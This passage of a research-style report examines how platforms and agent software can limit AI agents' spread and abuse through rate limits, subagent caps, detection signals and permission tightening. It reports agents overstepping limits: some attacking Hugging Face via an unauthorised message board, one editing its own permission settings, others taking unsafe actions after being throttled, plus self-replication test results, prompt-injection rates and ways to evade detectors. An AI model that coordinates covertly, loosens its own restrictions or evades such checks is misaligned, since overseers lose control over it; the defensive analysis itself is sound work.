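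The throttle mainly protects other people's computers, because it acts after the machine it runs on has become infected. Its effect therefore depends on how many owners install it. If each throttle slows an infected machine 200-fold and a fraction *a* of machines have one, a worm's growth rate falls to (1 − *a*) + *a*/200 of its original value.

| Machines with a throttle | Time the worm needs |
|---|---|
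| None | 10 minutes |
| 50% | 20 minutes |
| 90% | 1.6 hours |
| 99% | 11 hours |
| All | 33 hours |

If half of all owners installed the throttle, it would delay a worm's spread by only ten minutes. Using models and simulations, Wong and colleagues similarly found in *Dynamic Quarantine of Internet Worms* (2004) that filters on individual machines slowed a worm only in proportion to the number installed. Filters on the internet's main routers, they found, worked about as well as filters on every machine whose traffic passed through them.

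A public platform is in the same position as those routers because every post and message passes through its servers. It can throttle every account without asking operators to install anything, whereas a throttle in agent software works only if operators leave it on.

For agents, a rate limit would most naturally count new recipients. A platform could let an agent reply freely to people it already talks to but delay its messages to strangers. A limit of one stranger a second would be far too generous because it allows 86,400 a day. If the limit were one an hour and each contact had a 55% chance of infection, each infected agent would cause 0.55 new infections an hour. R, the average number of new infections each infected agent causes, would then stay below 1 only if someone cleaned up infected agents within 1.8 hours on average.

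This throttle wouldn't have stopped Zenity's posts, because the agents fetched those themselves. When agents read from a shared list, spread depends more on how many agents read each post than on how many messages each agent sends. The platform could instead show a new account's posts to a small share of agents until it has checked how those agents respond.

### Agents that start other agents

Many agents can start further agents, often called subagents, to work on parts of a task. If each agent starts b others, and this continues for d generations, the family contains

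1 + b + b² + … + bᵈ agents

With b = 5 and d = 3, the family can grow to 1 + 5 + 25 + 125 = 156 agents. A limit of 20 posts a day for each agent would then allow the family 3,120 posts a day. Lowering b to 2 would reduce the maximum to 15 agents. Lowering d to 1 instead, so that only the original agent may start others, would reduce it to six.

A cap on the number of subagents running at once has the same gap as GitHub's cap on open pull requests. If five run at a time and each takes ten minutes, a single agent can still start 720 a day. A cap on the total number started would prevent this. The developer could also set one shared allowance for an agent and all its descendants, which would limit their combined output however many there are. Each subagent would carry the original agent's identity and deduct every post, purchase or model call from the same balance. The $100 monthly spending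 cap in the Stripe and Cloudflare protocol would work this way if all subagents had to use the same payment token.

By default, OpenClaw, a widely used program for running personal agents, gives every session a tool for starting subagents, along with at least 14 other tools. Sidik and Rokach (2026), in *Beyond Static Sandboxing*, point out that an agent that only has to summarise a document can therefore start other agents as freely as one that manages servers. Their control system always withholds the subagent tool. In a test of 500 tasks, it intercepted 447 tool calls. Only eight were attempts to start another agent, and it blocked them all. The tasks came from the researchers' own list, so operators who use agents for large projects may need subagents more often.

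Narasimha (2026), in *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, lists the risk that agents will start so many tasks that they exhaust a quota or budget. He recommends rate limits, budget caps and circuit breakers, which halt an agent automatically when its activity passes a threshold. The paper is a design proposal and reports no measurements.

A family allowance still doesn't cover agents that cooperate but didn't start one another. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. An investigation by METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, found that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board and about 700 joined the attack, as Wu and colleagues report. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, or about 58 per agent. A limit of 100 messages per agent would have allowed 120,000 in total.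 Only a count across all of the operator's agents would have shown the size of the exchange.

Operators may also not realize that their agents can communicate. Wu and colleagues started two supposedly separate environments with the default settings of mini-SWE-agent, a coding agent, and passed data from one to the other over a shared network. Disconnecting the receiving environment from the network blocked the transfer, and the environment could still run programs. The number of contacts per copy can therefore be well above zero when the operator believes it is zero.

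### Copies on outside servers

An agent's subagents normally run on its operator's computers, and the operator can shut them down. A copy on a server rented elsewhere may keep running after the operator does so. To make such a copy, an agent needs a server, access to a language model and its own software, which is usually small.

The easiest way to get that access is to use a key to a model company's service. The company can then stop the copy by cancelling the key, and count together all copies that use one customer's keys. A copy that runs a downloaded or stolen model doesn't depend on any model company, but it needs much more powerful hardware and has to keep paying for it. If suitable hardware costs $10 an hour, each copy must earn $7,200 a month to keep running. A population whose copies earn half that on average can pay for only half as many copies the next month, so in effect R is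 0.5.

A hosting company can make it harder for an agent to copy itself onto rented machines by checking a new customer's identity, requiring a valid payment card and limiting how many machines a new account may rent. Like registration barriers on platforms, these checks don't help if the operator has already passed them for the agent. They also don't protect machines that the agent breaks into. Even if most suppliers are strict, an agent needs only one that accepts anonymous payment.

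The UK government's AI Security Institute tested the skills needed for replication separately in *RepliBench* (2025). Its 20 groups of tasks covered obtaining money and computing power, copying a model out of a secured system, installing it elsewhere and keeping it running. The five models tested could rent cloud servers, write programs that spread themselves and copy model files protected by simple security. They had difficulty passing identity checks and keeping a copy running reliably. With ten attempts at each task, the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a success rate above 50% in 15 of the 20 groups, but in only nine groups when tested on the hardest versions of the tasks.

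Models have improved since then. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, the institute said two leading models had success rates above 60% in its replication tests, compared with about 5% for models from 2023. It considered replication unlikely to succeed in real conditions and had seen no model attempt it spontaneously. Both publications predate the current models, so the 2025 models' trouble with identity checks is weak evidence that those checks would stop an agent now.

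## Signals that an account is risky

Most of the limits described so far apply to every account, so a platform has to set them loosely enough for its honest users. It can be stricter with accounts that are likely to cause harm if it can identify them. To do this, it uses risk signals, which are observations that change the estimated chance that an account is harmful, such as how fast the account posts or which other accounts share its payment card.

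Most researchers study whether software runs an account, not whether the account is harmful. An automated weather service is harmless, and a person can harass someone without software. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), a study of agents on company computers, adds that an agent does what its user asked with the user's own access rights. Its behaviour therefore doesn't show whether the company authorised it.

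### Speed and regularity

The simplest signal is the number of actions per hour. According to Jacobs, in *Reddit cracks down on bots with new labels and human verification*, unusually rapid posting is one reason Reddit asks an account to prove that a human runs it. People can also post very fast, for example while commenting on a football match.

Posting regularity is measured separately, often with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps between posts divided by the average gap. An account that posts exactly every four hours scores 0. Li used this measure on Moltbook to separate agents that followed a schedule (below 0.5) from agents that people were prompting (above 1). Of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3% scored below 0.5 and 54.8% scored above 1.

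This test can misclassify agents that post in bursts. Suppose an agent wakes every four hours and makes five posts one second apart. Four of every five gaps last a second and the fifth lasts almost four hours, which gives a coefficient of variation of about 2. Li's thresholds would classify this fully automatic agent as prompted by a person. *Form Without Function* (2026) found that 99 of the 100 most active persistent agents on Moltbook acted irregularly. The busiest had a median gap of 0.012 seconds, which is faster than any person could act.

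Li offers Moltbook's shutdown in February as a check on the method, but gives two incompatible accounts of the result. In one, irregular agents returned first because scheduled agents had to wait for their owners to notice the outage. In the other, scheduled agents returned first because they needed no attention. *Manufactured Authenticity* (2026), a study of online markets, more cautiously treats regular timing as "automation-consistent behavior".

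Regular timing can also come from a newspaper that schedules its posts. An agent can easily add random pauses, but long pauses also reduce its output, which is part of what the platform wanted.

### Typing and scrolling

Agents that use a website's ordinary interface type, scroll and move the mouse in recognizable ways. In *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) built a test site where visitors booked a flight, shopped and replied in a forum. They ran seven browsing agents 1,000 times each, recruited 56 students, and trained a classifier on four-fifths of the sessions. On the remaining fifth, the classifier identified visitors almost perfectly from their typing, scrolling and mouse movement, with an F1 score of 0.999 out of 1 (F1 combines missed and mistaken identifications). Browser characteristics, such as screen size and fonts, gave a score of 0.82. In a separate comparison, Cloudflare's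 bot detection caught one of the seven agents.

Several agents pasted text or filled in a field all at once. Three that pressed keys averaged 1.4 to 9.5 milliseconds between keystrokes, while the students typed far more slowly and less evenly. People who use dictation or a password manager also enter text all at once, so this signal can wrongly flag them.

The classifier got its near-perfect score on the same seven agents and the same students it learned from, and a new agent might type differently. An agent could also easily be disguised. Browser Use, one of the seven, sets its typing delay as a number in its public code. Anthropic's Claude for Chrome normally fills fields directly, but it typed key by key when instructed to. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) found that another agent, Skyvern, made human-like numbers of key presses and mouse movements, although the FP-Agent classifier could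 still recognise it from finer details. An agent that connects through a programming interface leaves no such traces.

### Repeated text and coordinated posting

A platform can find copied posts by matching text exactly, as Moltbook did. It can find near-copies by counting the words that two posts share. It can find rewordings by using a language model that turns each post into a list of numbers, since posts with similar meanings get similar lists.

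Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) tested these methods in *TeleTwin* on data from 195 public Telegram channels covering the Israel–Gaza and Iran–Israel conflicts in 2025. They inserted invented campaigns of 5, 10 or 20 channels, so they knew which channels worked together. A language model wrote ten ordinary posts a day for each campaign channel as cover, plus one or four posts that pushed the campaign's claim. The scores below give the chance that a detector ranks a random campaign channel above a random ordinary one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

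| What the detector compares | Campaign it finds well | Score | What weakens it | Score then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical text | Copied posts | 1.00 | Rewording each post | 0.36–0.53 |
| Links | Posts with the same link | 1.00 | Leaving out the link | No better than guessing |
| Timing | Posts within five minutes of each other | 0.95–0.97 | Spreading posts over six hours | 0.42–0.54 |
| Shared words | Reworded claims about a named group | 0.86–0.93 | Vague claims without names | 0.74–0.80 |
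| Meaning | Four campaign posts a day | 1.00 | One vague campaign post a day | 0.87–0.94 |

An operator with a language model can defeat the first three detectors at almost no extra cost. The detector that compares the meanings of posts was much harder to defeat, and it found campaigns that mixed Russian and English posts. To weaken it, the operator had to cut each channel's campaign posts from four a day to one, reducing the campaign's output by three-quarters.

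A detector that scores 0.87 still makes many mistakes. To catch eight of the ten channels in that campaign, it also flagged 16.6% of the ordinary channels, or about 32 if all 195 were active. Channels that relay the same news agencies looked most like a campaign. The detector flagged 29% of the channels that collect open-source intelligence and none of the eight Israeli channels.

Comparing meanings may become less useful as more ordinary users write with AI. When Antonakaki and Ioannidis replaced the real channels with simulated ones, the detector's score fell to about 0.6. A single language model wrote all the simulated channels, and their typical similarity score was about 40 times that of the real ones. Real users choose among many models and have their own opinions, so the simulation probably exaggerates the problem.

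Platforms can also look for machine-written text. People detect it barely better than chance, with an accuracy of 50–52% in research cited by *LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable* (2026). Software can do well when it has examples from the right model. In the Telegram study, a simple classifier separated simulated posts from real ones with a score of 0.96. However, such software would also flag honest people who use a model to translate or correct their writing.

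### Shared addresses, devices and payments

An operator can reword 1,000 posts for almost nothing, but still needs network addresses, devices, phone numbers or payment cards to run 1,000 accounts. Machine-written text therefore weakens signals based on content much more than signals based on shared infrastructure.

A platform can link accounts that share an item, such as a payment card or an address, and give more weight to items that few accounts use. For example, it could weight each link by 1/n, where n is the number of accounts that use the item. If only two accounts use a payment card, the link between them is 0.5, while two of the 2,000 accounts that share a university's address have a link of 0.0005. Even a strong link can be innocent, since a family may share a card.

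Device signals need care with agents. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, OpenAI's Atlas browser, Browser Use and Claude for Chrome had identical browser characteristics on the same type of computer, so accounts with matching characteristics may have unrelated operators. An agent can also easily report false details. Skyvern reported a New York time zone and a standard screen size whatever machine it ran on. But false details can contradict each other. ChatGPT Agent sometimes reported that it was on a Mac while pasting text with the Windows keyboard shortcut.

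To hide all links between accounts, an operator needs a separate address, device profile and payment method for each one, which makes each account more expensive.

### Follows and votes

Accounts in a campaign also have to support the same claim, product or post for the campaign to have any effect. The four coordinated accounts that flooded Moltbook in February wrote more varied comments than other accounts did, with an average similarity of 0.157 compared with 0.258. However, Li found 877 posts on which at least two of the four had commented, usually within 12 seconds of each other. The operator could have added delays, but the accounts would still have commented on the same posts.

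A platform can look for possible coordination between two accounts by dividing the number of posts both voted on by the number at least one of them voted on. If each account votes on 100 posts and 80 are the same, the overlap is 80/120, or 67%. If each then hides the pattern by voting on 400 more posts that the other doesn't vote on, the overlap falls to 80/920, or 9%. A limit on votes slows this down.

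A platform can also look for closely connected groups of accounts. *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (2026) suggests measuring k-cores, groups in which every account has links to at least k others in the group. Harmless groups, such as the members of a choir, may also form k-cores. An agent can easily follow thousands of strangers but has more trouble getting them to follow it back.

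Fake votes can be hidden among genuine ones. One of Zenity Labs' posts on Moltbook received 35 upvotes, 14 of them from the researchers' own accounts. Reddit removes nearly 2 million fake votes a day, according to MediaPost's *Reddit Infiltrated By Stealth AI In Brand Citation Race* (2026).

### Reports and declarations

User reports can reveal harm that software misses, such as a scam that starts in a friendly conversation. A platform can divide the number of reports against an account by the number of people who saw its posts, and give more weight to reports from users whose past reports were accurate. Someone with unpopular opinions may still attract many reports. Operators can use fake accounts to report rivals, and an agent that politely defrauds people may attract few reports until its victims notice.

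An agent can also declare that it is automated, through a label on its account or a signature on its requests. This helps the platform choose suitable limits, but the platform can infer very little from a missing declaration. Spammers won't declare their agents, and honest operators may stop declaring theirs if declared agents face stricter limits than undeclared ones.

### Accounts unlike those in the training data

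In *TRACE-Bot*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a detector for social media bots that run on language models. It combines profile details, patterns of posting and replying, and scores from two tools for detecting AI-written text. It measures repetition by writing each account's history as a string of letters, such as O for an original post and R for a repost, and checking how much the string can be compressed.

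The detector classified 98.5% of accounts correctly in the Fox8-23 dataset and 97.5% in BotSim-24. Its published results imply that it wrongly flagged about 1.8% of the people in the first and 4.5% in the second. In each case, the test accounts came from the same dataset as the training accounts.

The detector may have learned the quirks of those datasets. Using only profile details, it did just as well on Fox8-23 and better on BotSim-24, where it reached 99%. The people in Fox8-23 came from older collections than the bots, so even account age might help tell them apart. An operator can change many other profile details for free. Another detector, SEBot, correctly classified 93% of the accounts in Fox8-23 but only 60% in BotSim-24.

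A fairer test of a detector uses accounts from outside its training data. Qiao, Tang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Generalizable Social Bot Detection via Multi-Granularity Summarization and Domain-Invariant Learning* that detectors often lose accuracy on new datasets because the topics, platforms and types of bot differ. They trained their own detector on 13 datasets and tested it on two that researchers collected later. *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* recommends also testing detectors on innocent people who post as often as bots, since randomly chosen users are too easy to tell apart from bots.

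*SwarmReconGuard* (2026) looks for groups of agents that jointly probe a service while each agent appears harmless on its own. Its test used scripted programs on one artificial service, so it's unclear how well the method would detect groups of agents that run on language models.

### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose a platform has 1,000,000 accounts, of which 1% are harmful. A detector catches 95% of the harmful accounts and wrongly flags 1% of the others. It flags 9,500 of the 10,000 harmful accounts but also 9,900 of the 990,000 innocent ones, so more than half of its flags are wrong.

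The result depends heavily on how common harmful accounts are:

| Harmful accounts | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 950 | 9,990 | 9% |
| 1% | 9,500 | 9,900 | 49% |
| 10% | 95,000 | 9,000 | 91% |
| 50% | 475,000 | 5,000 | 99% |

Research datasets often resemble the last row. In Fox8-23, half of the accounts are bots, and 98% of TRACE-Bot's flags were correct. If 1% of accounts were harmful and its error rates stayed the same, TRACE-Bot would make about 9,900 correct flags and 17,400 wrong ones, so only 36% of its flags would be correct.

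Removal figures don't measure how often a platform removes legitimate accounts by mistake. Reddit removes around 100,000 bot or spam accounts a day, according to Jacobs. If 1% of those removals were wrong, Reddit would be removing 1,000 legitimate accounts a day.

### Combining signals

A second signal can remove most of the wrong flags. Suppose another detector is equally accurate and its mistakes are unrelated to the first detector's. If the platform acts only when both detectors flag an account, it acts against 9,025 harmful accounts and 99 innocent ones. Almost 99% of the accounts it acts against are then harmful, but it misses 975 harmful accounts instead of 500.

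Likelihood ratios simplify this calculation. A signal's likelihood ratio is the share of harmful accounts that trigger it divided by the share of innocent accounts that do, here 95% / 1% = 95. The odds that an account is harmful start at 1 to 99, and each flag multiplies them by 95. One flag raises the odds to 95 to 99, and two raise them to 9,025 to 99, or about 91 to 1.

Multiplying in this way works only if the signals are independent among harmful accounts and also among innocent ones. Posting speed and regular timing often aren't, because a scheduling tool can cause both. Suppose half of the innocent accounts that the first detector flags also trigger the second. The platform then flags 4,950 innocent accounts along with the 9,025 harmful ones, so the odds that a flagged account is harmful are 1.8 to 1 instead of the 91 to 1 that multiplying gives.

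The correct formula is:

combined ratio = ratio of the first signal × ratio of the second among accounts that triggered the first

In this example the second ratio is 95% / 50% = 1.9. A platform can estimate this ratio by having staff review a random sample of accounts that the first detector flagged. It can also choose signals with different causes, such as a shared payment card and posts with similar meanings.

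### Sharing signals with model providers

A model provider may have evidence that a platform lacks, such as the operator's instructions and the agent's activity on other sites. Suppose an operator tells an agent to write 500 restaurant reviews by 500 invented customers. The provider receives that instruction, while the review site receives only plausible reviews from 500 accounts. But the provider may not know whether the operator plans to publish the reviews or use them to test software, whereas the site knows that someone posted them as genuine.

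Combining this evidence could greatly reduce the number of wrong flags. In the example with 9,500 correct and 9,900 wrong flags, suppose providers could independently confirm half of the harmful accounts while wrongly implicating one innocent account in 1,000. The platform would then have a list of 4,750 harmful accounts and about ten innocent ones. Combining evidence wouldn't help with operators who run their own models, and an operator could split a task among providers so that each request looked ordinary.

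Platforms and AI providers have to match their records before they can share signals. A platform has an account and a network address, while a provider has a customer and an access key. A signed agent identity could connect the two. The companies could also compare hashes, which are short codes computed from a text or phone number, but changing one comma in a post changes its hash. Hashing also hides phone numbers poorly, because a computer can try all 10 billion possible ten-digit numbers. The companies would also have to agree on what a flag means, how long it lasts and who corrects mistakes.

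Members of the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, an industry body, already share hashes of terrorist images and videos. Hashes work for files that people copy, but much less well for text that a model rewrites each time.

Ferrara (2026), in *Social bot detection in the age of ChatGPT*, suggests that organisations could use federated learning to cooperate while protecting users' privacy. Each company trains a shared detector on its own data and sends the others only the changes to the detector, not its users' records. The companies could learn what bots generally look like, but a platform couldn't find out which instruction produced a particular post.

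Matching individual records raises stronger privacy objections. People tell AI systems about their health, work and relationships, and a provider that searched those conversations for a platform would expose these details as well as any spam. A match could also reveal the person behind an anonymous account. The provider could limit the exposure by sharing no text and answering only a narrow question, for example whether it has suspended the customer for spam.

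A mistake could also spread from one company to another. If a platform wrongly flags someone and tells the provider, the provider may suspend that person too. The platform might then treat the suspension as independent confirmation, although it came from the platform's own error.

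## Tightening permissions when risk rises

Permission tightening means reducing what an account or agent may do when its estimated risk rises, usually automatically and reversibly. A platform that knows many of its flags are wrong can keep these restrictions mild and easy to undo. For example, an account's limit might drop from 20 posts a day to five, then return to 20 after two weeks without further problems.

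### The control loop

The process has five steps, which the platform repeats for as long as the account exists:

1. **Score.** The platform combines its risk signals into an estimate of how likely the account is to be harmful.
2. **Compare.** It checks the estimate against a threshold.
3. **Restrict.** If the estimate is above the threshold, the platform reduces what the account may do.
4. **Observe.** It keeps collecting signals while the restriction is in force.
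5. **Restore.** If the estimate falls far enough, it returns some or all of the permissions.

Platforms can choose among several restrictions, which differ in how much of an account's activity they stop and how much the platform can still learn about it.

| Step | What the account can do | What the platform can still learn |
|---|---|---|
| Full access | Post up to the normal limits | How it behaves and how people respond |
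| Slower posting | Publish a few posts a day | What it posts and how people respond |
| Held posts | Submit posts that appear only after approval | What it wants to publish |
| Drafts only | Write posts that nobody else can read | What it writes, if the platform examines drafts |
| Step-up check | Nothing in public until its holder supplies extra proof, such as a face scan | Whether anyone can supply the proof |
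| Suspension | Appeal | Only what the holder says in the appeal |

A restriction can also distort the signal that triggered it. Suppose a platform flags an account for posting 100 times an hour and limits it to five. The account's speed then looks normal, although its operator has changed nothing. If the platform treats this as good behaviour and lifts the limit, the account speeds up again, and the cycle may repeat indefinitely. The platform can prevent this by counting refused attempts as well as published posts, which would show that the agent is still trying to post 100 times an hour.

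### When a restriction is worth its cost

A restriction does more good than harm on average when

p × H > (1 − p) × C

Here p is the probability that the account is harmful, H is the harm the restriction would prevent if the account is harmful, and C is the loss it would cause an innocent account holder. The condition is equivalent to p > C / (C + H), so a restriction needs less evidence when it would cause an innocent account holder less loss.

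Suppose a harmful account would do $10 of damage over the next week, and the platform can respond in three ways. The last two columns show how high p must be for each response to be better than doing nothing, and for it to be better than the next milder response.

| Restriction | Harm prevented (H) | Cost if innocent (C) | Better than nothing above | Better than the milder step above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
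| Slower posting | $6 | $0.50 | 8% | 8% |
| Held posts | $8 | $3 | 27% | 56% |
| Suspension | $10 | $50 | 83% | 96% |

If p is 20%, slower posting is worthwhile because it prevents an average of 0.2 × $6 = $1.20 of harm and costs innocent people an average of 0.8 × $0.50 = $0.40. Suspension would prevent an average of $2 of harm but cost innocent people an average of $40. At 50%, holding posts would be better than doing nothing but worse than slowing them, because it prevents $2 more harm but costs an innocent user $2.50 more. A platform that suspends accounts whenever suspension is better than doing nothing will therefore suspend too many.

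In the earlier example where 1% of accounts were harmful, a single flag from a good detector raised the probability that an account was harmful to 49%. That would justify slowing the account's posting here, but not holding its posts. A second, independent flag raised the probability to almost 99%, which would justify suspension.

The thresholds depend heavily on the kind of harm. If a malicious software package could do $100,000 of damage and a one-day hold costs an innocent developer $100, the hold is worthwhile if p exceeds 0.1%. So a package registry could reasonably hold every new developer's first upload, but a social network that held every newcomer's first comment would probably do more harm than good.

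The main benefit of a step-up check is information, so it doesn't fit neatly into the table. Suppose p is 20%, and 95% of innocent users pass the check but only 30% of harmful ones do. After a pass, p falls to 7%, which is too low to justify even slowing the user's posts. After a failure, it rises to 78%. The check can thus make an uncertain case clearer whether the user passes or fails, and it takes an honest user a minute.

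### Tightening quickly and loosening slowly

With a single threshold, an account whose risk score hovers near it may lose and regain permissions several times a day. A platform can avoid this by using two thresholds, for example restricting an account when its score exceeds 60 and restoring its permissions only when the score falls below 30. Between 30 and 60, the account keeps whatever permissions it has.

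Old evidence should also count for less, since operators repair faulty agents and owners recover stolen accounts. Suppose a burst of spam raises an account's score from 0 to 80, and the score halves every ten days. If the platform lifts the restriction when the score falls below 30, the restriction lasts about 14 days. With a single threshold of 60, it would end after about four days, and a minor new signal could soon trigger it again.

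An operator can exploit this decay by waiting. If each account can misbehave for one day and then needs 14 days to recover, an operator with 15 accounts always has one ready. At 10 cents each, the 14 extra accounts cost $1.40. The platform can prevent this by reducing the score only when it observes acceptable behaviour, since two weeks without posts is no evidence that the operator has changed.

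Limits can similarly fall at once and recover gradually. For example, a platform could halve an account's daily limit after each violation and add one post for each clean day. An account that drops from 20 posts to 10 then needs ten clean days to recover. An account that commits a violation every four days eventually cycles between four and eight posts a day. The platform doesn't have to decide whether this operator is malicious or careless, because the limit depends on the account's conduct.

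### Privileges that accounts earn

A platform can also give new accounts few permissions and let them earn more. English Wikipedia generally requires an account to be at least four days old and to have made ten edits before it can change partly protected articles. The rules for bots are stricter. An operator has to describe the bot's task to a group of experienced volunteers, who usually require a short trial before approving it. Administrators can block a bot that malfunctions or strays from the approved task.

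An agent can easily make ten harmless edits and wait four days on each of 1,000 accounts, but getting 1,000 bot applications past human reviewers is much harder. However, the reviewers' time also limits how many useful bots Wikipedia can admit.

GitHub uses earned status in its temporary interaction limits, which restrict a whole project's visitors for a while. It first offered them for discussions that had become heated, and each limit expired after 24 hours, according to GitHub's *Introducing temporary interaction limits*. A project's owner can now choose a duration of 24 hours, three days, a week, a month or six months, as GitHub's *Limiting interactions for your personal account* explains. There are three levels:

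- The mildest restricts accounts less than 24 hours old that have not contributed before.
- The next restricts everyone who has not already contributed to the project's main code.
- The strictest restricts everyone without permission to change the code directly.

GitHub exempts collaborators, the people an owner has already invited to work on the project, from the first two levels.

The owner turns on the limit when they judge that the project is in trouble, so GitHub doesn't need to score each visitor's risk. A visitor cannot lift the limit by supplying proof on the spot. The limit expires automatically, so strangers won't be locked out forever if the owner forgets to remove it. An attacker can get past the mildest level by registering accounts a day early. The next level is much harder to evade, because each account needs a contribution that the project has accepted, but it also shuts out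 every honest newcomer.

### Asking for proof of a person

In March 2026, Reddit announced that it may ask accounts showing signs of automation to confirm that a person is behind them, and that it may restrict accounts that fail, according to Help Net Security's *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity*. The company was considering passkeys (login keys stored on a device that its owner usually unlocks with a fingerprint, face or PIN), biometric checks by an outside company, and government identity services. Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, said that whichever system Reddit used would not reveal a person's real identity to Reddit or their username to the outside company.

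Honest operators can run openly automated accounts instead of posing as people. Since 31 March, Reddit has labelled the profiles of automated accounts. It marks apps built with its own tools "Developer Platform App" and other automated accounts that it has identified or registered "App". Reddit also encourages people to keep their automated and personal accounts separate, Help Net Security reports. The platform can then restrict a faulty agent without stopping its owner from posting, though it should still link the two accounts if it wants to give each operator a single allowance.

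X introduced a similar check in October 2026. When its systems detect bot-like activity, X asks the account holder to submit a selfie video or use Face ID or Touch ID, Apple's face and fingerprint readers (Hutchinson, 2026, *X adds liveness check to counter bots*). X also plans to let people prove they are human by waving a hand in front of the camera.

X has also announced a narrower check for stolen accounts. When an account posts about cryptocurrency for the first time, X locks it until the holder verifies their identity, according to U.Today's *Elon Musk's X to Take Drastic Measures Against Crypto Scam*. The trigger is well chosen because criminals who take over a celebrity's account often use it to promote a worthless token. A thief who has only the password can't easily pass the identity check, and the rule barely affects owners who never discuss cryptocurrency. It doesn't protect accounts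 whose owners already post about cryptocurrency.

Google's *Take, manage & use a selfie video* says that users may have to record a selfie video to unlock certain features or services, so that Google can verify that software didn't create or use the account for abuse such as spamming. Users who can't or won't record one keep access to the rest of their account.

At best, all these checks show that a person was present when the platform asked, not that the person writes the posts. An operator can scan their own face and then hand the account back to an agent. If the platform doesn't compare faces across accounts, the operator can also hire people to pass the checks. At $5 an hour and one minute per check, each check costs about 8 cents, less than many accounts cost. Repeating the check and limiting how many accounts one face or device can verify both raise the cost.

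### From the JASON report to RATION

An agent's own software can run the same loop by reducing the tools or data the agent may use. This approach builds on risk-based access control, which decides whether to allow an action by estimating its risk instead of relying only on the user's rank or role. JASON, an independent group that advises the US government on science and national security, proposed this kind of control in a 2004 report. Du and colleagues write that later researchers mostly studied how to estimate the risk of a single access, and that few organisations adopted risk-based control. They suggest that older methods worked well enough while the users were people.

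The RATION system applies the idea to agents by adding up risk over a whole task. It sorts the user's request into a category, such as scheduling, and then sets two kinds of rules.

Some of RATION's rules come from the user's request. If the user asks an agent to email Alice and spend no more than $200, RATION blocks emails to anyone else and payments above $200. It also blocks tools that agents don't normally need for that category of task. These are hard blocks, so the agent can't override them by insisting.

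The other rules limit the total number of tool calls, the number of calls that change data or contact someone outside, and the amount of text the model processes. RATION sets each threshold at the 95th percentile of past harmless runs of similar tasks. If new tasks resemble the old ones, about 5% of harmless runs will exceed any given threshold, and between 5% and 15% will exceed at least one of the three.

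When an agent is about to cross one of these thresholds, RATION holds the action, prompts the agent to reconsider whether the user's request requires it, and multiplies the threshold by 1.5. If the agent proposes the action again, it will usually go through. A threshold of 20 calls would rise to 30 after one intervention, 45 after two and about 1,150 after ten. These soft thresholds therefore loosen after each warning, the opposite of limits that fall at once and recover slowly. They can help a misled agent notice its mistake, but they hardly restrain one that persists.

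Du and colleagues tested RATION on DTap, a collection of simulated tasks in 14 fields, where attackers hid instructions in the material that agents read. Without a defence, the agent carried out the attacker's goal in 38.7% of runs. With RATION, this fell to 16.5%, and the agent completed the user's task in 69.1% of runs, up from 65.7%. A simpler defence that removed more of the agent's tools reduced successful attacks to 11.2%, but the agent then completed only 27.3% of its tasks.

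Most of the benefit came from the hard blocks. In DTap's telecommunications tasks, the rules taken from the user's request cut successful attacks from 42.3% to 14.7%, and restricting the tools cut them to 6.4%. Adding the soft thresholds made no difference. On AgentDyn, a set of more open-ended tasks, the thresholds reduced successful attacks from 5.9% to 1.4%, but the share of tasks completed under attack also fell, from 63.6% to 57.3%. Replacing the 95th percentile with the 80th or with the highest value in the past runs changed the rate of successful attacks by less than half a percentage point on both sets.

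Attackers who knew how RATION worked succeeded more often. Two methods that refined attacks over as many as 200 attempts per task succeeded in 12.0% and 15.7% of the telecommunications tasks. All the successful attacks altered the agent's tool descriptions, which RATION treats as trustworthy. After the researchers added a step that restored the original descriptions, both rates fell to 1.2%.

In a smaller experiment, a website refused an agent's request with a 429 (rate limit) error. The undefended agent took an unsafe action, such as searching more widely than the user had authorised, in 11.1% of runs, compared with none when it used RATION. A platform that slows an agent down may therefore lead it to look for another route, which is a further reason for the agent's own software to enforce limits too.

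These experiments test whether someone else can hijack an agent, not whether its operator can use it to abuse a platform. RATION treats the operator's request as trustworthy. If the operator asks for 10,000 spam comments, the comments match the request, and past runs of similar spam tasks would make the volume look normal. Platforms therefore still need their own limits on operators.

Du and colleagues suggest that when an agent breaks a rule, products with a user present could ask that user what to do. However, Michael and Roesner (2026) note in *How Agents Ask for Permission* that people who receive too many prompts often grant too many permissions. They examined five commercial agents in May and June 2026 and found that users often had to choose between frequent prompts and an AI reviewer that offered little transparency or control. Asking only when risk is unusually high could reduce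 the number of prompts, but the permission system would have to identify those moments reliably.

Limiting an agent to the tools its task requires can also leave it with tools an attacker can use. AgentWarden, which Sidik and Rokach built to withhold tools that agents don't need, also uses a trust level from 0 to 5. For example, an agent can run system commands only at level 4 or above. On AgentDojo, a widely used test of hidden instructions, AgentWarden reduced the attack success rate only from 90.3% to 88.9%. An agent that needs email for its task can still send the attacker an email. Limits on whom it may write to, like those RATION takes from the user's request, address that problem more directly.

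### Limits an agent cannot edit

Tightening an agent's permissions achieves little if the agent can loosen them again. Some agent programs let agents change their own settings, including the ones meant to contain them. *When the Agent Edits Its Own Limits* (Hossain and Mahmud, 2026) describes an agent that lacked write access to its user's home folder. When the user requested a new file, the agent added that folder to its list of permitted locations and then created the file.

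Hossain and Mahmud tested how often an agent loosens a protected setting, using 12 requests that it could satisfy by doing so. Half of the requests named the setting, and the rest only described the desired outcome, such as reaching the agent from a laptop on the same network. With no defence, GPT-5.6 Luna saved a forbidden change in 25 of 72 runs. They attribute the changes to compliance, since loosening the setting was the shortest way to do what the user had asked.

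Written prohibitions worked only when their wording matched the request. The table shows how many runs ended with a forbidden change.

| Defence | Request named the setting | Request described the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 of 36 | 8 of 36 |
| Instructions that named the forbidden settings | 0 of 36 | 10 of 36 |
| Instructions that described the forbidden effects | 19 of 36 | 0 of 36 |

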